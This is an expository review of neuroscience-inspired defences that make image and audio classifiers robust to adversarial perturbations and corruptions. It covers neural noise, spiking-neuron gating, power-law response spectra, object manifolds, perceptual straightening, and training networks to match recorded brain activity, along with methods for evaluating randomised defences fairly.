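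They also tested whether the noise hides attacks. For each image, they recorded many noisy responses to the original and to slightly attacked versions, then trained a linear classifier to distinguish them. It often failed for the weakest attacks and did better as the attacks grew and the network's accuracy fell. This fits the idea that noise conceals small perturbations. But for the ImageNet network, they first compressed each response from 1.6 million values to 5,000 random combinations of them, which would weaken a signal about 18-fold relative to independent noise of equal strength. A classifier given the full responses might have separated the two sets.

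Too much noise also hides the objects. As Dapello and colleagues increased the Gaussian noise in a small CIFAR-10 network, its accuracy on clean images fell, while its accuracy under attack rose and then fell. With Poisson-like noise, accuracy under attack levelled off instead of falling.

Their hearing experiment shows that the benefit extends to sound. The network had to identify which of 793 words was spoken in the middle of a two-second recording. It added Gaussian noise to the output of a fixed front end, whose 211 frequency filters imitated the ear, and passed the result to a ResNet-50. The attacks changed the sound wave by up to 0.001 at each moment, about 1% of the recording's typical level. The most robust network, whose noise was nearly as strong as the average signal, was only slightly less accurate under these attacks than an adversarially trained network. It took 18 hours to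 train, compared with 114 for the adversarially trained one. Switching off the noise at test time removed some of the benefit but left the network clearly more robust than one trained without noise.

### Noise shaped like the perturbation

If noise protects best along its own directions, engineers could choose those directions. Preble, Venkatesh and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Variability Enhances Artificial Network Robustness*, tried this with a small convolutional network and Fashion-MNIST, a set of 28-by-28-pixel grey pictures of clothing:

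1. Train the network normally.
2. Run clean and altered versions of the training images through it, and record how the alteration changes the activity of one layer.
3. Compute the covariance of these changes, which describes how much each unit changes and which units change together.
4. Add Gaussian noise with this covariance to the layer, freeze the layers up to that point and retrain the rest on clean images.

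They compared this structured noise with two kinds of independent noise of the same average variance, one with a separate strength for each unit and one with the same strength everywhere. The table gives accuracy in per cent. The attacks have size 0.16, for pixel values between 0 and 1.

| Change to the test images | Structured noise | Independent, varied strength | Independent, equal strength | No noise |
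|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Auto-PGD attack | 33 | 8 | 4 | 0 |
| Square attack, which uses no gradients | 75 | 71 | 59 | 6 |
| Motion blur | 64 | 29 | 29 | 30 |
| Rotation | 63 | 31 | 30 | 28 |
| Lower contrast | 49 | 18 | 16 | 23 |
| Elastic distortion | 77 | 79 | 79 | 79 |

The large gains on blur and rotation are not evidence that the network copes with unfamiliar changes, because Preble and colleagues by default shaped the noise using the same kind and strength of alteration that they then tested. Noise shaped by one natural alteration usually gave little or no protection against another. Noise shaped by attacks transferred better. Even noise shaped by the network's responses to random pixel noise worked about as well against gradient-based attacks as attack-shaped noise did, and slightly better against the strongest attacks.

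Ordinary methods remained competitive with structured noise. Against projected gradient descent attacks of size 0.1, adversarial training reached 74% accuracy and structured noise 57%. Adding random noise to the images during training and testing generally did better than structured noise against weak and moderate attacks. Structured noise also lowered accuracy on unattacked images. Preble and colleagues repeated the main comparison with a vision transformer on CIFAR-10 and again found an advantage for structured noise, but only at suitable noise strengths.

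### Spiking networks

Spiking neural networks are closer to biology than the networks described so far, because their units communicate through separate spikes over time. A standard unit adds incoming current to a voltage, which leaks away at a fixed rate, and fires when the voltage reaches a threshold. Some researchers make the transmission of spikes random. Bai, Wang and Yu (2025), in *A Brain-Inspired Gating Mechanism Unlocks Robust Computation in Spiking Neural Networks*, instead used a gate with no randomness of its own, which makes the voltage leak faster when more input arrives:

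$$\frac{dV}{dt}=-\Big(g_l+\sum_i C_iD_i\Big)V+\sum_i W_iD_i$$

*V* is the voltage, $g_l$ the fixed leak, $D_i$ the current from input *i*, $W_i$ its ordinary weight and $C_i$ its effect on the leak. An unexpected burst of input raises the voltage but also increases the leak, which partly cancels the rise.

Bai and colleagues derived a lower voltage variance for the gated unit than for the standard unit when an input's two weights rise and fall together. With one input, $g_l=C=W=1$, an average current of 1 and noise of strength 0.2, their formulas give a variance of 0.0025 for the gated unit and 0.02 for the standard unit. But the gate also halves the average voltage, so the signal-to-noise ratio improves only 1.4-fold even though the noise's standard deviation falls 2.8-fold. The variance alone therefore overstates the advantage. The formulas also describe random disturbances, not attacks.

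Zha, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Representation Learning for Spiking Neural Networks based on Conditional Information Bottleneck*, left the neurons unchanged and altered the training objective. They split the information that a network's activity *S* carries about an input *X* into two parts:

$$I(X;S)=I(S;Y)+I(X;S\mid Y)$$

The first part is information about the label *Y*. The second is any other information in the activity about the particular input, and training penalises an upper bound on it. On Fashion-MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, training this way improved accuracy under most of the noise conditions and under the attacks tested, without adversarial training. The penalty may remove useful details as well as fragile ones, since an object's pose and subtype also belong to the second part.

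### Testing a random defence

Random defences often looked strong because attackers followed a gradient that changed with every noise sample. Suppose that the gradient for one pixel value averages 0.1, but noise gives each sample a standard deviation of 0.5. One sample then points in the right direction only 58% of the time. An adaptive attack averages *k* samples before each step:

$$\hat g=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k}\nabla_x L(x,\eta_j)$$

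Here $\eta_j$ is the *j*-th noise sample. Averaging $k$ samples reduces the random error by a factor of $\sqrt{k}$, so the direction is right 74% of the time with 10 samples and 95% with 64. An evaluator should also run the finished attack more than once. If a network answers an attacked image correctly in 70% of passes, an attacker who can submit it ten times has a 97% chance of causing at least one error.

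VOneNet's gains against tiny perturbations hold up well. In the 2021 experiments, averaging more than eight gradient samples had no significant effect. Some benefit remained when Dapello and colleagues switched off the noise, and random gradients cannot explain it because the attacker's gradients were then exact. The hearing network passed similar checks, including a search over step sizes and numbers of steps. But at the standard CIFAR-10 perturbation size of 8/255, Su and Kempe's attack reduced the VOneBlock network's accuracy to chance.

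The result for structured noise is less certain, because Preble and colleagues do not report averaging gradients. Auto-PGD found far more errors than the gradient-free Square attack, so the gradients were useful. But structured noise is strongest in the directions that attacks exploit, and it may disturb the gradients more than independent noise does. Structured noise could lose some of its advantage against an attack that averages gradients.

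Attacking a spiking network also requires a smooth approximation of the spike's gradient, because a spike either happens or does not. A poor approximation can make a spiking network look robust even if it has no randomness. If the network is random, the attacker needs both a good approximation and averaging over the randomness.

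## The geometry of neural population responses

Noise spreads a population's responses to one image into a small cloud of points. The average responses to thousands of different images form a much larger cloud, and its shape may also affect robustness. In mouse V1, this shape is close to a theoretical limit beyond which tiny changes to an image could cause very large changes in the response. Imposing similar shapes on artificial networks has made some small ones harder to attack, though the most brain-like shape was often not the best. Adversarial training makes a network's geometry somewhat more brain-like as a by-product.

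### Splitting the cloud into components

Principal component analysis describes the shape of a cloud by splitting its variance among perpendicular directions. The first principal component is the direction in which the points vary most, the second is the direction of greatest remaining variation, and so on. If two neurons always respond alike, their cloud is a line and the first component holds all the variance. If they vary independently and equally, the cloud is round and both components have the same variance.

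Stringer, Pachitariu and colleagues (2019), in *High-dimensional geometry of population responses in visual cortex*, recorded about 10,000 neurons in the V1 of awake mice that viewed 2,800 photographs. Each photograph appeared twice, so the researchers could count only the variance that recurred and exclude noise. The variance of the *n*-th component followed a power law,

$$\lambda_n = c\,n^{-\alpha}$$

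with the exponent α close to 1. The hundredth component therefore had about a tenth of the variance of the tenth. Photographs have a power-law spectrum of their own, but the one in the mice persisted after the researchers had removed it from the images.

A small exponent means that many components have substantial variance, so the neurons can carry a lot of distinct information. If the exponent is large, the neurons' responses are mostly redundant, which wastes capacity but protects the information they carry. Stringer and colleagues suggested that an exponent near 1 is a compromise and supported this with a theorem.

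### The smoothness condition

Suppose that the stimuli can vary in *d* independent ways. The theorem states that, in an infinitely large population, the response can change smoothly with the stimulus only if the component variances fall faster than a power law with exponent

$$\alpha_c = 1+\frac{2}{d}$$

For *d* = 4 the critical exponent is 1.5, and for *d* = 8 it is 1.25. For natural images *d* is very large, so the critical exponent is barely above 1, close to the value measured in the mice. The theory also predicts larger exponents for simpler sets of images, and Stringer and colleagues confirmed this in further recordings.

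Late components can make the population response too sensitive to small changes in an image. Early components follow coarse features and change gradually as the image changes, whereas late ones follow fine features and can change completely after a small alteration. Each late component has little variance, but there are many of them, and if their variances shrink too slowly, their combined response to a tiny change has no upper limit.

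A simplified case shows where 2/*d* comes from. Let each component be a wave across the space of stimuli. The number of waves with a frequency below *k* grows as $k^d$, so the *n*-th wave has a frequency of about $n^{1/d}$. A wave's squared sensitivity to a small change is its variance times its squared frequency, so the total is proportional to

$$\sum_n n^{-\alpha}\,n^{2/d}=\sum_n n^{-(\alpha-2/d)}$$

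This sum is finite only if α − 2/*d* is greater than 1. With *d* = 8 and α = 1, the sum quadruples as the number of components increases from 100 to 10,000, and it grows without limit as more are added. With α = 1.5, it rises by only 26% over the same range and always stays below 4.6.

The theorem doesn't fully account for robustness. It gives a necessary condition for smoothness, so a population can meet it and still not be smooth. Even a smooth response can be very steep, and attackers exploit steepness. Any real network also has a finite number of units, so the sum is finite whatever the exponent.

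### A second look at the mouse spectrum

The match between theory and data now looks less exact. Pospisil and Pillow (2024), in *Revisiting the high-dimensional geometry of population responses in visual cortex*, showed that the original method of excluding noise tends to underestimate the exponent. Reanalysing the same recordings with a new method, they found a broken power law, with an exponent of about 0.5 for the first ten components and about 1.2 for the rest. Under this spectrum, 357 components account for 75% of the variance, compared with 902 under a power law with exponent 1. The version published in 2025 also reports a broken power law. An exponent of 1.2 satisfies the smoothness condition when *d* is above 10, so mouse V1 may still be smooth, but it is not at the limit of smoothness.

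Tatsukawa and Teramae (2025), in *The cortical critical power law balances energy and information*, question whether crossing the limit would do any harm. They calculated the Fisher information, which measures how precisely an observer could distinguish similar stimuli from noisy responses. In their 2024 preprint, they report that it stays constant below the critical exponent instead of falling. They explain the brain's exponent as a balance between information and energy use. But their result concerns random noise, and a population that precisely encodes every tiny difference between images might still pass on an adversarial perturbation.

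### Imposing the spectrum on networks

To test whether a brain-like spectrum causes robustness, Nassar, Sokol and colleagues (2020), in *On 1/n neural representation and robustness*, forced it on small networks that classified MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. They added a penalty to the training objective:

$$R=\frac{\beta}{N}\sum_{n\ge 10}^{N}\left[\left(\frac{\lambda_n}{\gamma_n}-1\right)^2+\max\left(0,\ \frac{\lambda_n}{\gamma_n}-1\right)\right]$$

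Here *N* is the number of units in the layer, β sets the strength of the penalty, and $\gamma_n$ is the target variance, which falls as 1/*n*. The second term penalizes variance above the target more than an equal shortfall. A component with 1.5 times its target variance adds 0.75 to the sum, while one with half its target adds 0.25.

In a network with one hidden layer of 2,000 units, the penalty clearly improved accuracy under a one-step attack and projected gradient descent, without any adversarial examples in training. Nassar and colleagues acknowledge that the result was far below the state of the art.

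In networks with more layers, the effect depended on where Nassar and colleagues applied the penalty. In a fully connected network with three hidden layers, imposing the spectrum on the last one did not improve robustness, but imposing it on all three did. In a convolutional network, the last layer alone was enough. They also made the fully connected network more fragile by whitening its middle layer, which gives every component equal variance. Giving the last layer a 1/*n* spectrum did not repair the damage. The theorem covers only the path from image to final response, not the layers in between, but a late layer apparently cannot undo sensitivity that an earlier one has created.

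Jacobian regularisation reduces sensitivity more directly, by penalising the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels. Networks trained this way resisted attacks better than the spectrally regularised ones, and their spectra did not follow 1/*n*. The spectral penalty worked better only in the convolutional network on images with random noise.

Nassar and colleagues tried only an exponent of 1. Gerum, Pirlot and colleagues (*Different Spectral Representations in Optimized Artificial Neural Networks and Brains*, 2022) tried a range of target exponents, using a simpler penalty proportional to the gap between the measured exponent and the target. The table gives the exponents that worked best.

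| Network | Images | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| One hidden layer | MNIST | About 3 | 2 to 3 |
| Three hidden layers | MNIST | 2.4 to 3 | About 2 |
| Convolutional | MNIST | Low values | No clear optimum |
| Convolutional | CIFAR-10 | Below 1 | About 3 |

An exponent of 1 was therefore rarely best, and on CIFAR-10 the best exponent for clean accuracy differed from the best one against attacks. Gerum and colleagues suggest that a brain needs many components because it performs many tasks, whereas a network that only sorts images into ten categories can manage with a few. They also discuss *Investigating Power laws in Deep Representation Learning* (Ghosh, Mondal and colleagues, 2022), which reported that the most accurate networks had exponents near 1 without any spectral penalty. Successful training may lead to that exponent even if forcing a network to have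 it brings no benefit.

The two sets of experiments are hard to reconcile. In the shallow network of Nassar and colleagues, the penalty spread the variance over many more components than ordinary training did, and robustness improved. Gerum and colleagues improved robustness in a similar network by concentrating the variance in fewer components. The networks differed in their activation functions and in the range of components that the penalty covered, and either difference could matter. Perhaps the exponent is too crude a summary, since it describes how fast the variances fall but not what the components represent.

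Low dimensionality alone does not protect a network either. *On the Interaction of Compressibility and Adversarial Robustness* (2025) describes a small MNIST network whose training pushed the weights, rather than the responses, towards a few dominant directions. The harder training pushed, the less accurate the network was under attack, and the drop was dramatic. A few strong directions in the weights may give an attacker an efficient way to change the network's output.

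All these networks are tiny by current standards. In *Bidirectional Representational Alignment Between Biological and Artificial Neural Networks*, Kostousov, Kaushik and Laschowski (2026) have since imposed a range of exponents on a ResNet-50, so the method works at a larger scale. They measured how this changed the network's match with monkey IT, but did not test the network's robustness.

### The spectra of robust networks

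Kong, Margalit and colleagues (2022), in *Increasing neural network robustness improves match to macaque V1 eigenspectrum*, measured the spectra of networks that were already robust. They first checked that the power law extends beyond mice. In recordings of 166 macaque V1 neurons, the exponent was again close to 1, although so few neurons give only a rough estimate. *Universal scale-free representations in human visual cortex* reports a power law in human brain scans too.

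Adversarially trained versions of ResNet-50 and ResNet-18 had higher exponents than normally trained versions in every layer that Kong and colleagues compared. The robust networks' exponents were still far below 1, so these networks resisted small attacks without meeting the smoothness condition. Across 40 models, the exponent was only weakly correlated with accuracy under attack (*R* = 0.36) and accounted for about 13% of the variation. This correlation also depended on the regression method the researchers used to choose which layer of each model to measure.

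The units' preferred spatial frequencies predicted robustness somewhat better. Many units in ordinary networks respond best to very fine stripes, but few neurons in macaque V1 do. Models whose preferred frequencies were closer to those of V1 tended to be more robust (*R* = 0.54). Late components mostly carry fine detail, so a steeper spectrum may partly reflect a network ignoring high frequencies. This was also a leading explanation for the gains from fixed front ends.

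In these comparisons, the spectrum changed because the training changed. They show that robustness can lead to a steeper spectrum, but not whether a steeper spectrum would make a large network robust.

### Object manifolds

The spectrum pools responses to all images, whichever objects they show, so two networks could have identical spectra even if responses to cats and dogs were far apart in one and mixed together in the other. To capture that difference, researchers study object manifolds. An object manifold is the set of a population's responses to one object under all its variations, such as changes in position, size, pose and lighting. Its radius measures how far the responses extend from their centre, and its dimension is the number of independent directions in which they spread.

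The radius directly limits the margin for error. Suppose that two manifolds are spheres of radius *R* whose centres are a distance *s* apart, and that a later layer separates them with a flat boundary halfway between. The response nearest the boundary has a margin of

$$m=\frac{s}{2}-R$$

If *s* is 10 and *R* is 3, the margin is 2. If *R* grows to 4, the margin halves. Neural noise similarly reduces the margin, because it enlarges the cloud around every response.

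A wide margin helps only if the network does not magnify small changes to the image too much. If the margin is *m* and the network magnifies any change by at most a factor of *K*, an attack must be at least *m*/*K* in size to cross the boundary. With a margin of 2 and *K* = 4, no attack smaller than 0.5 can succeed. Training that doubled all the distances between responses would double both the margin and *K*, so it would not make the network more robust.

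Dimension matters because one population has to represent many objects. Capacity is the largest number of objects per unit that a flat boundary can typically separate when each object belongs at random to one of two groups. For *N* units and objects that are single points, the limit is about 2*N* objects. Now let each object's responses extend without limit in *D* directions. The boundary must run parallel to all of these directions, or it would cut through a manifold. For *P* objects, that uses up *PD* of the *N* dimensions and leaves *N* − *PD* for separating the centres, so

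$$P=2(N-PD),\qquad \frac{P}{N}=\frac{1}{D+\tfrac12}$$

A population of 1,000 units could then separate about 2,000 points, 667 lines, or 95 manifolds of dimension 10. Real manifolds have a finite radius, so their capacity lies between the value for points and this lower limit. At capacity the margin is zero, but a network below capacity has many possible boundaries, including some with a wide margin.

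Ren, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Geometric origin of adversarial vulnerability in deep learning*, tried to produce robustness by imposing compact and well-separated classes. They trained a fully connected network one layer at a time, with a penalty for each layer:

$$\mathcal{L}=\left|\frac{d_{\text{between}}}{d_{\text{within}}}-\rho\right|$$

The two *d* terms are the squared distances between responses to images of different classes and of the same class, and ρ is a target ratio slightly above 1. Each layer also had to support classification through a fixed random readout. On MNIST and a greyscale version of CIFAR-10, the network was about as accurate as one trained in the usual way, and it lost accuracy more slowly under attack and random noise. Its deeper layers were the most robust. The late components of its spectrum also shrank faster than those of the ordinary network, as the smoothness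 theory suggests.

This is fairly direct evidence that imposed geometry can help a small network, though the ordinary network also differed in that it trained all its layers together. Ren and colleagues used only a one-step attack and Gaussian noise in their main experiments. Ruling out gradient masking would require many-step and gradient-free attacks.

### Straighter paths through video

Geometry can also describe how responses change over time. Each frame of a video is a point in the space of pixels, and the sequence of frames traces a path. The path is usually very crooked, because even a smoothly moving edge switches pixels on and off abruptly. The visual system tends to represent the same frames along a straighter path, which is called perceptual straightening. On a straight path, the next frame is easy to predict by continuing in the same direction.

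Researchers measure curvature as the average angle between successive steps:

$$c_t=\arccos\left(\frac{v_t\cdot v_{t+1}}{\lVert v_t\rVert\,\lVert v_{t+1}\rVert}\right),\qquad v_t=r_t-r_{t-1}$$

where $r_t$ is the response to frame *t*. Three responses on a line give an angle of 0°, while a path that goes one unit right and then one unit up gives 90°. Experiments by Hénaff and colleagues in 2019 and 2021 found straightening in human perception and in the V1 of monkeys, where the curvature was about 10° lower than in pixels on average.

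Ordinary image classifiers do not straighten videos in this way. Toosi and Issa (2023), in *Brain-like Representational Straightening of Natural Movies in Robust Feedforward Neural Networks*, found that a ResNet-50 trained only on still images does straighten them if it is trained adversarially or on images with added Gaussian noise. They also computed evenly spaced points between a network's responses to the first and last frames of a video and converted these points back into images. The images resembled the real intermediate frames for the robust networks but were blurry for the standard network.

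Straightness did not mean that a network was good at recognising objects. The noise-trained networks correctly labelled between 10.6% and 39.4% of clean ImageNet photographs, compared with 75.4% for the standard ResNet-50. Under a very small attack, of L2 size 0.1, the best of them kept 36.0% accuracy. The standard network's accuracy fell much further, to 52.3%, but was still higher.

*Exploring Perceptual Straightness in Learned Visual Representations* (Harrington, DuTell et al., 2023) compared a wider range of networks. Every adversarially trained classifier had straighter responses than its normally trained counterpart. Among ResNet-50s trained on CIFAR-10, those that straightened videos more were also more accurate under attack. Straighter responses also came with steadier predictions. On videos unlike the training images, the probability that an adversarially trained ResNet-50 assigned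 to the correct label varied less from frame to frame.

The link does not extend to all kinds of robustness. Several leading models on ImageNet-C did not straighten videos, and neither did networks designed to tolerate small shifts of the image. A network can therefore handle common corruptions without brain-like straightness. This does not contradict the result for noise training, since those models became robust by other methods. The task also matters, as Harrington and colleagues found no such benefit in networks that outline objects or predict the next frame, whose output has to follow every movement in the scene.

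Front ends modeled on V1, an early visual area, straightened responses in a network's first stages, but the effect often disappeared in later layers. In both studies, lasting straightness in image classifiers came mainly from training against perturbations. Neither study trained a network to have straight responses and then attacked it, so their results do not show that straightness itself protects a network.

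## Training networks to match recorded brain activity

Neural regularisation trains a network to classify pictures and, at the same time, to match activity recorded from an animal's neurons while it looked at images. Unlike copying V1's filters, noise and spectrum, this doesn't require neuroscientists to have already described the features being copied. The method has made small networks more robust to noise and to very weak attacks. But scrambled recordings have sometimes produced much of the same benefit, and in one case a simple comparison of pixels worked as well as the real data.

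### Adding brain data to the objective

Neural regularisation adds a second term to the ordinary classification loss:

$$L = L_{\text{class}} + \alpha\,L_{\text{neural}}$$

$L_{\text{neural}}$ measures the mismatch between the network's activity and the recordings, and α sets how much the mismatch counts. The two terms can use different images, so the images the animal saw do not need labels. The network uses the brain data only during training.

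A network's units do not correspond one to one with recorded neurons, so researchers often compare how similar two images look to each population. Li, Brendel and colleagues (2019), in *Learning From Brains How to Regularize Machines*, used the cosine similarity

$$S_{ij}=\frac{(r_i-\bar r)\cdot(r_j-\bar r)}{\lVert r_i-\bar r\rVert\,\lVert r_j-\bar r\rVert}$$

where $r_i$ is the population response to image *i* and $\bar r$ is the average response to all images. A value of 1 means that two images shift the population away from its average in the same direction, and −1 means that they shift it in opposite directions. The values for all pairs form a similarity matrix. Li and colleagues computed one matrix for the brain and one for the network, and penalised each pair of images by

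$$\left[\operatorname{arctanh}(S^{\text{net}}_{ij})-\operatorname{arctanh}(S^{\text{brain}}_{ij})\right]^2$$

The arctanh function stretches the scale near 1 and −1, so a mismatch between 0.90 and 0.95 increases the loss more than one between 0 and 0.05.

For example, suppose two neurons fire 6 and 5 spikes for image A, 5 and 6 for image B, and 1 and 1 for image C. Both neurons average 4 spikes, so the responses relative to the average are (2, 1), (1, 2) and (−3, −3). In a network with three units that each respond only to their own image, the responses differ equally between all three pairs of images.

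| Pair | Similarity in the brain | Similarity in the network | Penalty |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| A and B | 0.80 | −0.50 | 2.72 |
| A and C | −0.95 | −0.50 | 1.61 |
| B and C | −0.95 | −0.50 | 1.61 |

The largest penalty is for A and B, so training mainly pushes the network to respond to those two images more alike.

Federer, Zylberberg and colleagues (2019), in *Improved object recognition using neural networks*, also matched similarity matrices, but without subtracting the average response. Dapello, Kar and colleagues (2022), in *Aligning Model and Macaque Inferior Temporal Cortex Representations Improves Model-to-Human Behavioral Alignment*, used centred kernel alignment (CKA), which compares two matrices as wholes:

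$$\text{CKA}=\frac{\sum_{ij}K_{ij}M_{ij}}{\sqrt{\sum_{ij}K_{ij}^2\,\sum_{ij}M_{ij}^2}}$$

*K* and *M* contain the products $(r_i-\bar r)\cdot(r_j-\bar r)$ for the brain and the network respectively, without dividing by the vectors' lengths. An image such as C, which moves the neurons' responses far from their average, therefore has more influence on CKA. CKA reaches 1 when one matrix is a multiple of the other, and it is 0.73 in the three-image example.

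A network can also learn to predict the recorded responses directly. Safarani, Nix and colleagues (2021), in *Towards robust vision by multi-task learning on monkey visual cortex*, attached a readout to one of the network's layers and trained the network to predict each neuron's spike count. Li and colleagues consider this a looser constraint than matching the similarity matrix. If the network stretches its responses in some directions, the similarity matrix changes, but a readout can compensate.

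### Gains on noise and weak attacks

The four experiments used different animals, brain areas and networks. CORnet-Z is a small network whose blocks correspond to V1, V2, V4 and IT, and CORnet-S is a deeper, recurrent version. CIFAR-100 resembles CIFAR-10 but has 100 categories.

| Study | Recordings | Images shown to the animals | Network and test images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | About 8,000 neurons at a time in mouse V1 | 5,100 photographs | ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 |
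| Federer and colleagues | 392 neurons in the V1 of three anaesthetised macaques | 270 photographs | CORnet-Z, CIFAR-100 |
| Safarani and colleagues | 458 neurons in the V1 of two awake macaques | 24,075 photographs | VGG-19, Tiny ImageNet |
| Dapello and colleagues (2022) | 188 neurons in macaque IT | 2,880 pictures of objects | CORnet-S, similar pictures and ordinary photographs |

At the heaviest noise Li and colleagues tested, the regularised network labelled about 50% of CIFAR-10 images correctly, compared with about 20% for the ordinary network. Safarani and colleagues tested 14 common corruptions, none of which appeared in training, and found improvements on nine. The gains were in noise, blur and digital effects, but not in weather corruptions as a group. VOneNet, whose front end also imitates V1, has a similar weakness.

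Federer and colleagues' regularised networks were slightly more accurate on clean pictures and more robust when 10 to 50% of the training labels were wrong. Wrong labels are a problem with the training data, and the study did not test altered images, so it provides little evidence about unfamiliar inputs.

Dapello and colleagues tested their networks against projected gradient descent attacks, all of them very weak. Mineault and colleagues list accuracy improvements of 20.9 percentage points at an L-infinity size of 0.001 and 13.3 points at an L2 size of 0.25. The improvements were about 10 points on ordinary photographs.

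The IT experiment also included recordings from monkeys whose data were not used in training. Networks that matched IT better in those animals also made errors more like people's and were more robust to attack. But Dapello and colleagues found that neither improvement extended to object categories missing from the recordings. The networks may have learned how IT represents particular objects, rather than a generally robust way of processing images. If so, the method would need recordings for every category that a network has to recognise.

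### Shuffled and random targets

Any extra term in the objective restricts what a network can learn, and this restriction alone might improve the network. Researchers therefore repeat the training with scrambled or unrelated targets to test whether the content of the recordings matters. Li and colleagues measured the smallest perturbation that changed each of four networks' answers, and compared the networks' medians over 1,000 test images with pixel values between 0 and 1.

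| Target for the similarity matrix | L-infinity size | L2 size |
|---|---:|---:|
| None | 0.0025 | 0.09 |
| Shuffled mouse V1 | 0.0030 | 0.11 |
| A layer of an ordinary trained network | 0.0028 | 0.11 |
| Mouse V1 | 0.0034 | 0.13 |

The mouse data worked best, but the shuffled matrix produced about half as much gain. The best result, 0.0034, is less than one brightness level out of 255. Li and colleagues report 0.029 for adversarial training, more than eight times as much.

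Federer and colleagues shuffled their data differently, reassigning each neuron's responses to random images. The network trained on shuffled responses was almost as accurate as the one trained on real responses. They also tried two sets of random numbers as targets, one with the same mean and spread as the V1 data and one with a much higher mean. To measure the quality of each network's mistakes, they counted how many stayed within the correct broad group, such as calling a hamster a mouse. The share was 22.8% with no target, 23.9% with either real or shuffled V1 data, and 23.7% with V1-like random numbers, but only 22.6% with the higher-mean random numbers.

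A short calculation suggests why the mean matters. For long random responses with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the cosine similarity used by Federer and colleagues is typically about

$$\frac{\mu^2}{\mu^2+\sigma^2}$$

With the V1-like values of 0.495 and 0.582, the target similarity is 0.42, so the network is trained to keep its responses to different images moderately different. With a mean of 5, the target similarity is 0.99, so the network is trained to respond almost identically to every image. The V1-like targets may therefore help by spreading out the network's responses, which requires no information about what the monkeys saw. Federer and colleagues found that units' responses varied more after training on V1 data. However, stronger regularisation kept increasing this variation after accuracy had begun to fall, so greater variation cannot be the whole explanation.

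Safarani and colleagues found no benefit from shuffled data. This suggests that the benefit came from the real recordings, but shuffling may be a weaker control when a network predicts responses directly. Shuffled responses are unrelated to the images, so the easiest solution is to predict each neuron's average, and the readout can do this without changing the rest of the network. The training procedure also learned how much weight to give each task, and it would give less weight to a task the network could not do.

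Shuffled targets can also make a network worse, as Jain, Sumbetla and Cottrell (2026) found in *Monkey upload*. They trained CORnet-Z on CIFAR-100 while matching its layers to recordings from macaque V1, V4 and IT, and tested it on 19 corruptions. They compared three losses:

- **Deep canonical correlation analysis** looks for combinations of network activity and neural activity that rise and fall together.
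- **InfoNCE** makes the network's response to an image resemble the brain's response to the same image more than its responses to other images.
- **VICReg** also brings the two responses to each image together, while keeping the features varied and discouraging them from duplicating one another.

With canonical correlation, shuffling the neural data greatly reduced accuracy on all 19 corruptions. But with the real data from all three areas, the network was no more accurate than an unregularised one on any of them. We can therefore conclude that the real data help only if the network trained with them outperforms both one trained with shuffled data and one trained with no neural term.

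VICReg met both conditions for contrast, fog and frost. It also significantly improved accuracy on saturated colours, but not on any of the other 15 corruptions. In the detailed results, InfoNCE improved accuracy only on altered contrast, and shuffling did not change that improvement. Jain and colleagues trained ten networks for each condition and corrected for the number of comparisons, so these mostly negative results deserve some weight. But CORnet-Z labels only about 45% of clean CIFAR-100 images correctly, and a larger network might benefit more.

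### Are recordings necessary?

Attias, Pehlevan and Obeid (2024), in *Pixel-Based Similarities as an Alternative to Neural Data*, calculated how similar images were directly from their pixel values. These similarities had a correlation of 0.83 with the mouse V1 similarities that Li and colleagues had used as a training target. Attias and colleagues then trained networks to match the pixel similarities, without using any brain data.

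Raw pixel similarity helped somewhat against noise and one attack, but not against perturbations computed on another network. Networks did better with a cruder target that replaces similarities above 0.8 with almost 1, those below −0.8 with almost −1, and all others with 0. This trains the network to treat nearly identical pictures as the same and pairs between the two thresholds as unrelated. Under noise and both attacks, these networks were as robust as those trained on mouse V1. Neither method helped against SimBA, an attack that changes an image one component at a time.

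The attacks in these experiments had no access to the network's gradients, so the two methods might differ under stronger attacks, but the recordings were unnecessary under the conditions tested. Attias and colleagues also found that their networks relied more on low spatial frequencies than unregularised networks did, which would protect them against perturbations made of fine detail.

Recordings from later brain areas are harder to explain this way. *Dissociating spatial frequency reliance from adversarial robustness advantages* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2026) studied networks trained to match human brain activity, recorded with functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) while people viewed photographs. fMRI tracks blood flow, and each measurement averages over tens of thousands of neurons. Networks matched to later areas of the ventral stream resisted attacks better than those matched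 to V1. Random and shuffled targets gave no such benefit.

Shao and colleagues first looked at which spatial frequencies the attacks on each network had changed. The more robust a network was, the more the attacks on it concentrated on a middle band of 28 to 56 cycles per image, which people need to recognise objects (rank correlation 0.98). Robust networks also relied more on very low frequencies, below 3.5 cycles per image (0.87).

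To test whether these preferences caused the robustness, the researchers trained new networks on sets of photographs in which 30% or 50% of the images kept their structure only in a chosen frequency band. At all other frequencies, they scrambled the positions of the light and dark stripes. The networks came to rely on the chosen band, but favouring the middle band, either alone or together with the low band, made them easier to attack. Favouring only low frequencies helped a little, although it changed the networks' frequency preferences far more than training on brain data had.

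Shao and colleagues conclude that the shift in frequencies is mostly a by-product of learning more human-like representations. They acknowledge that changing the training images might not have the same effect as building frequency preferences into individual units. Their result is consistent with the pixel experiment, in which pixel similarity stood in for mouse V1, an early area whose responses stay close to the image. Later areas group images in ways that pixel similarity does not capture. Earlier work they cite found that giving networks only the coarse geometry of human responses produced qualitatively the same benefit, which would explain why recordings as blurred as fMRI can help.

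### Why clean images might help on perturbed ones

The animals and people in these experiments saw only unperturbed images, so it is not obvious why their responses should protect a network against noise or attacks. One possibility is that the recordings show the network which features to use. Suppose that a coarse feature *c* and a fine feature *f* both equal +1 for dogs and −1 for cats in the labelled images. The network decides from

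$$y=w_c\,c+w_f\,f$$

Any positive weights give the correct labels, and training might produce weights of 0.2 for *c* and 0.8 for *f*. An attack that flips *f* on a dog picture then changes the output from 1 to −0.6, which means "cat". If the recorded neurons respond only to *c*, training the network to match them pushes it to ignore *f*, and the same attack fails. The recordings don't need to include responses to attacked images, but they must include responses to some images in which *c* and *f* disagree. Otherwise the network could match the neurons using either feature.

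Safarani and colleagues showed that a network can gain robustness by learning to predict responses derived from a more robust network. They trained one network, the Oracle, on both clean and corrupted images. They then fitted a readout that converted the Oracle's activity into simulated V1 responses, and recorded these responses to clean images only. A new network that learned to predict the simulated responses became nearly as robust as the Oracle on most corruptions, although it had never seen a corrupted image. The network trained on real monkey data was often close to the Oracle in robustness too, but not on weather corruptions.

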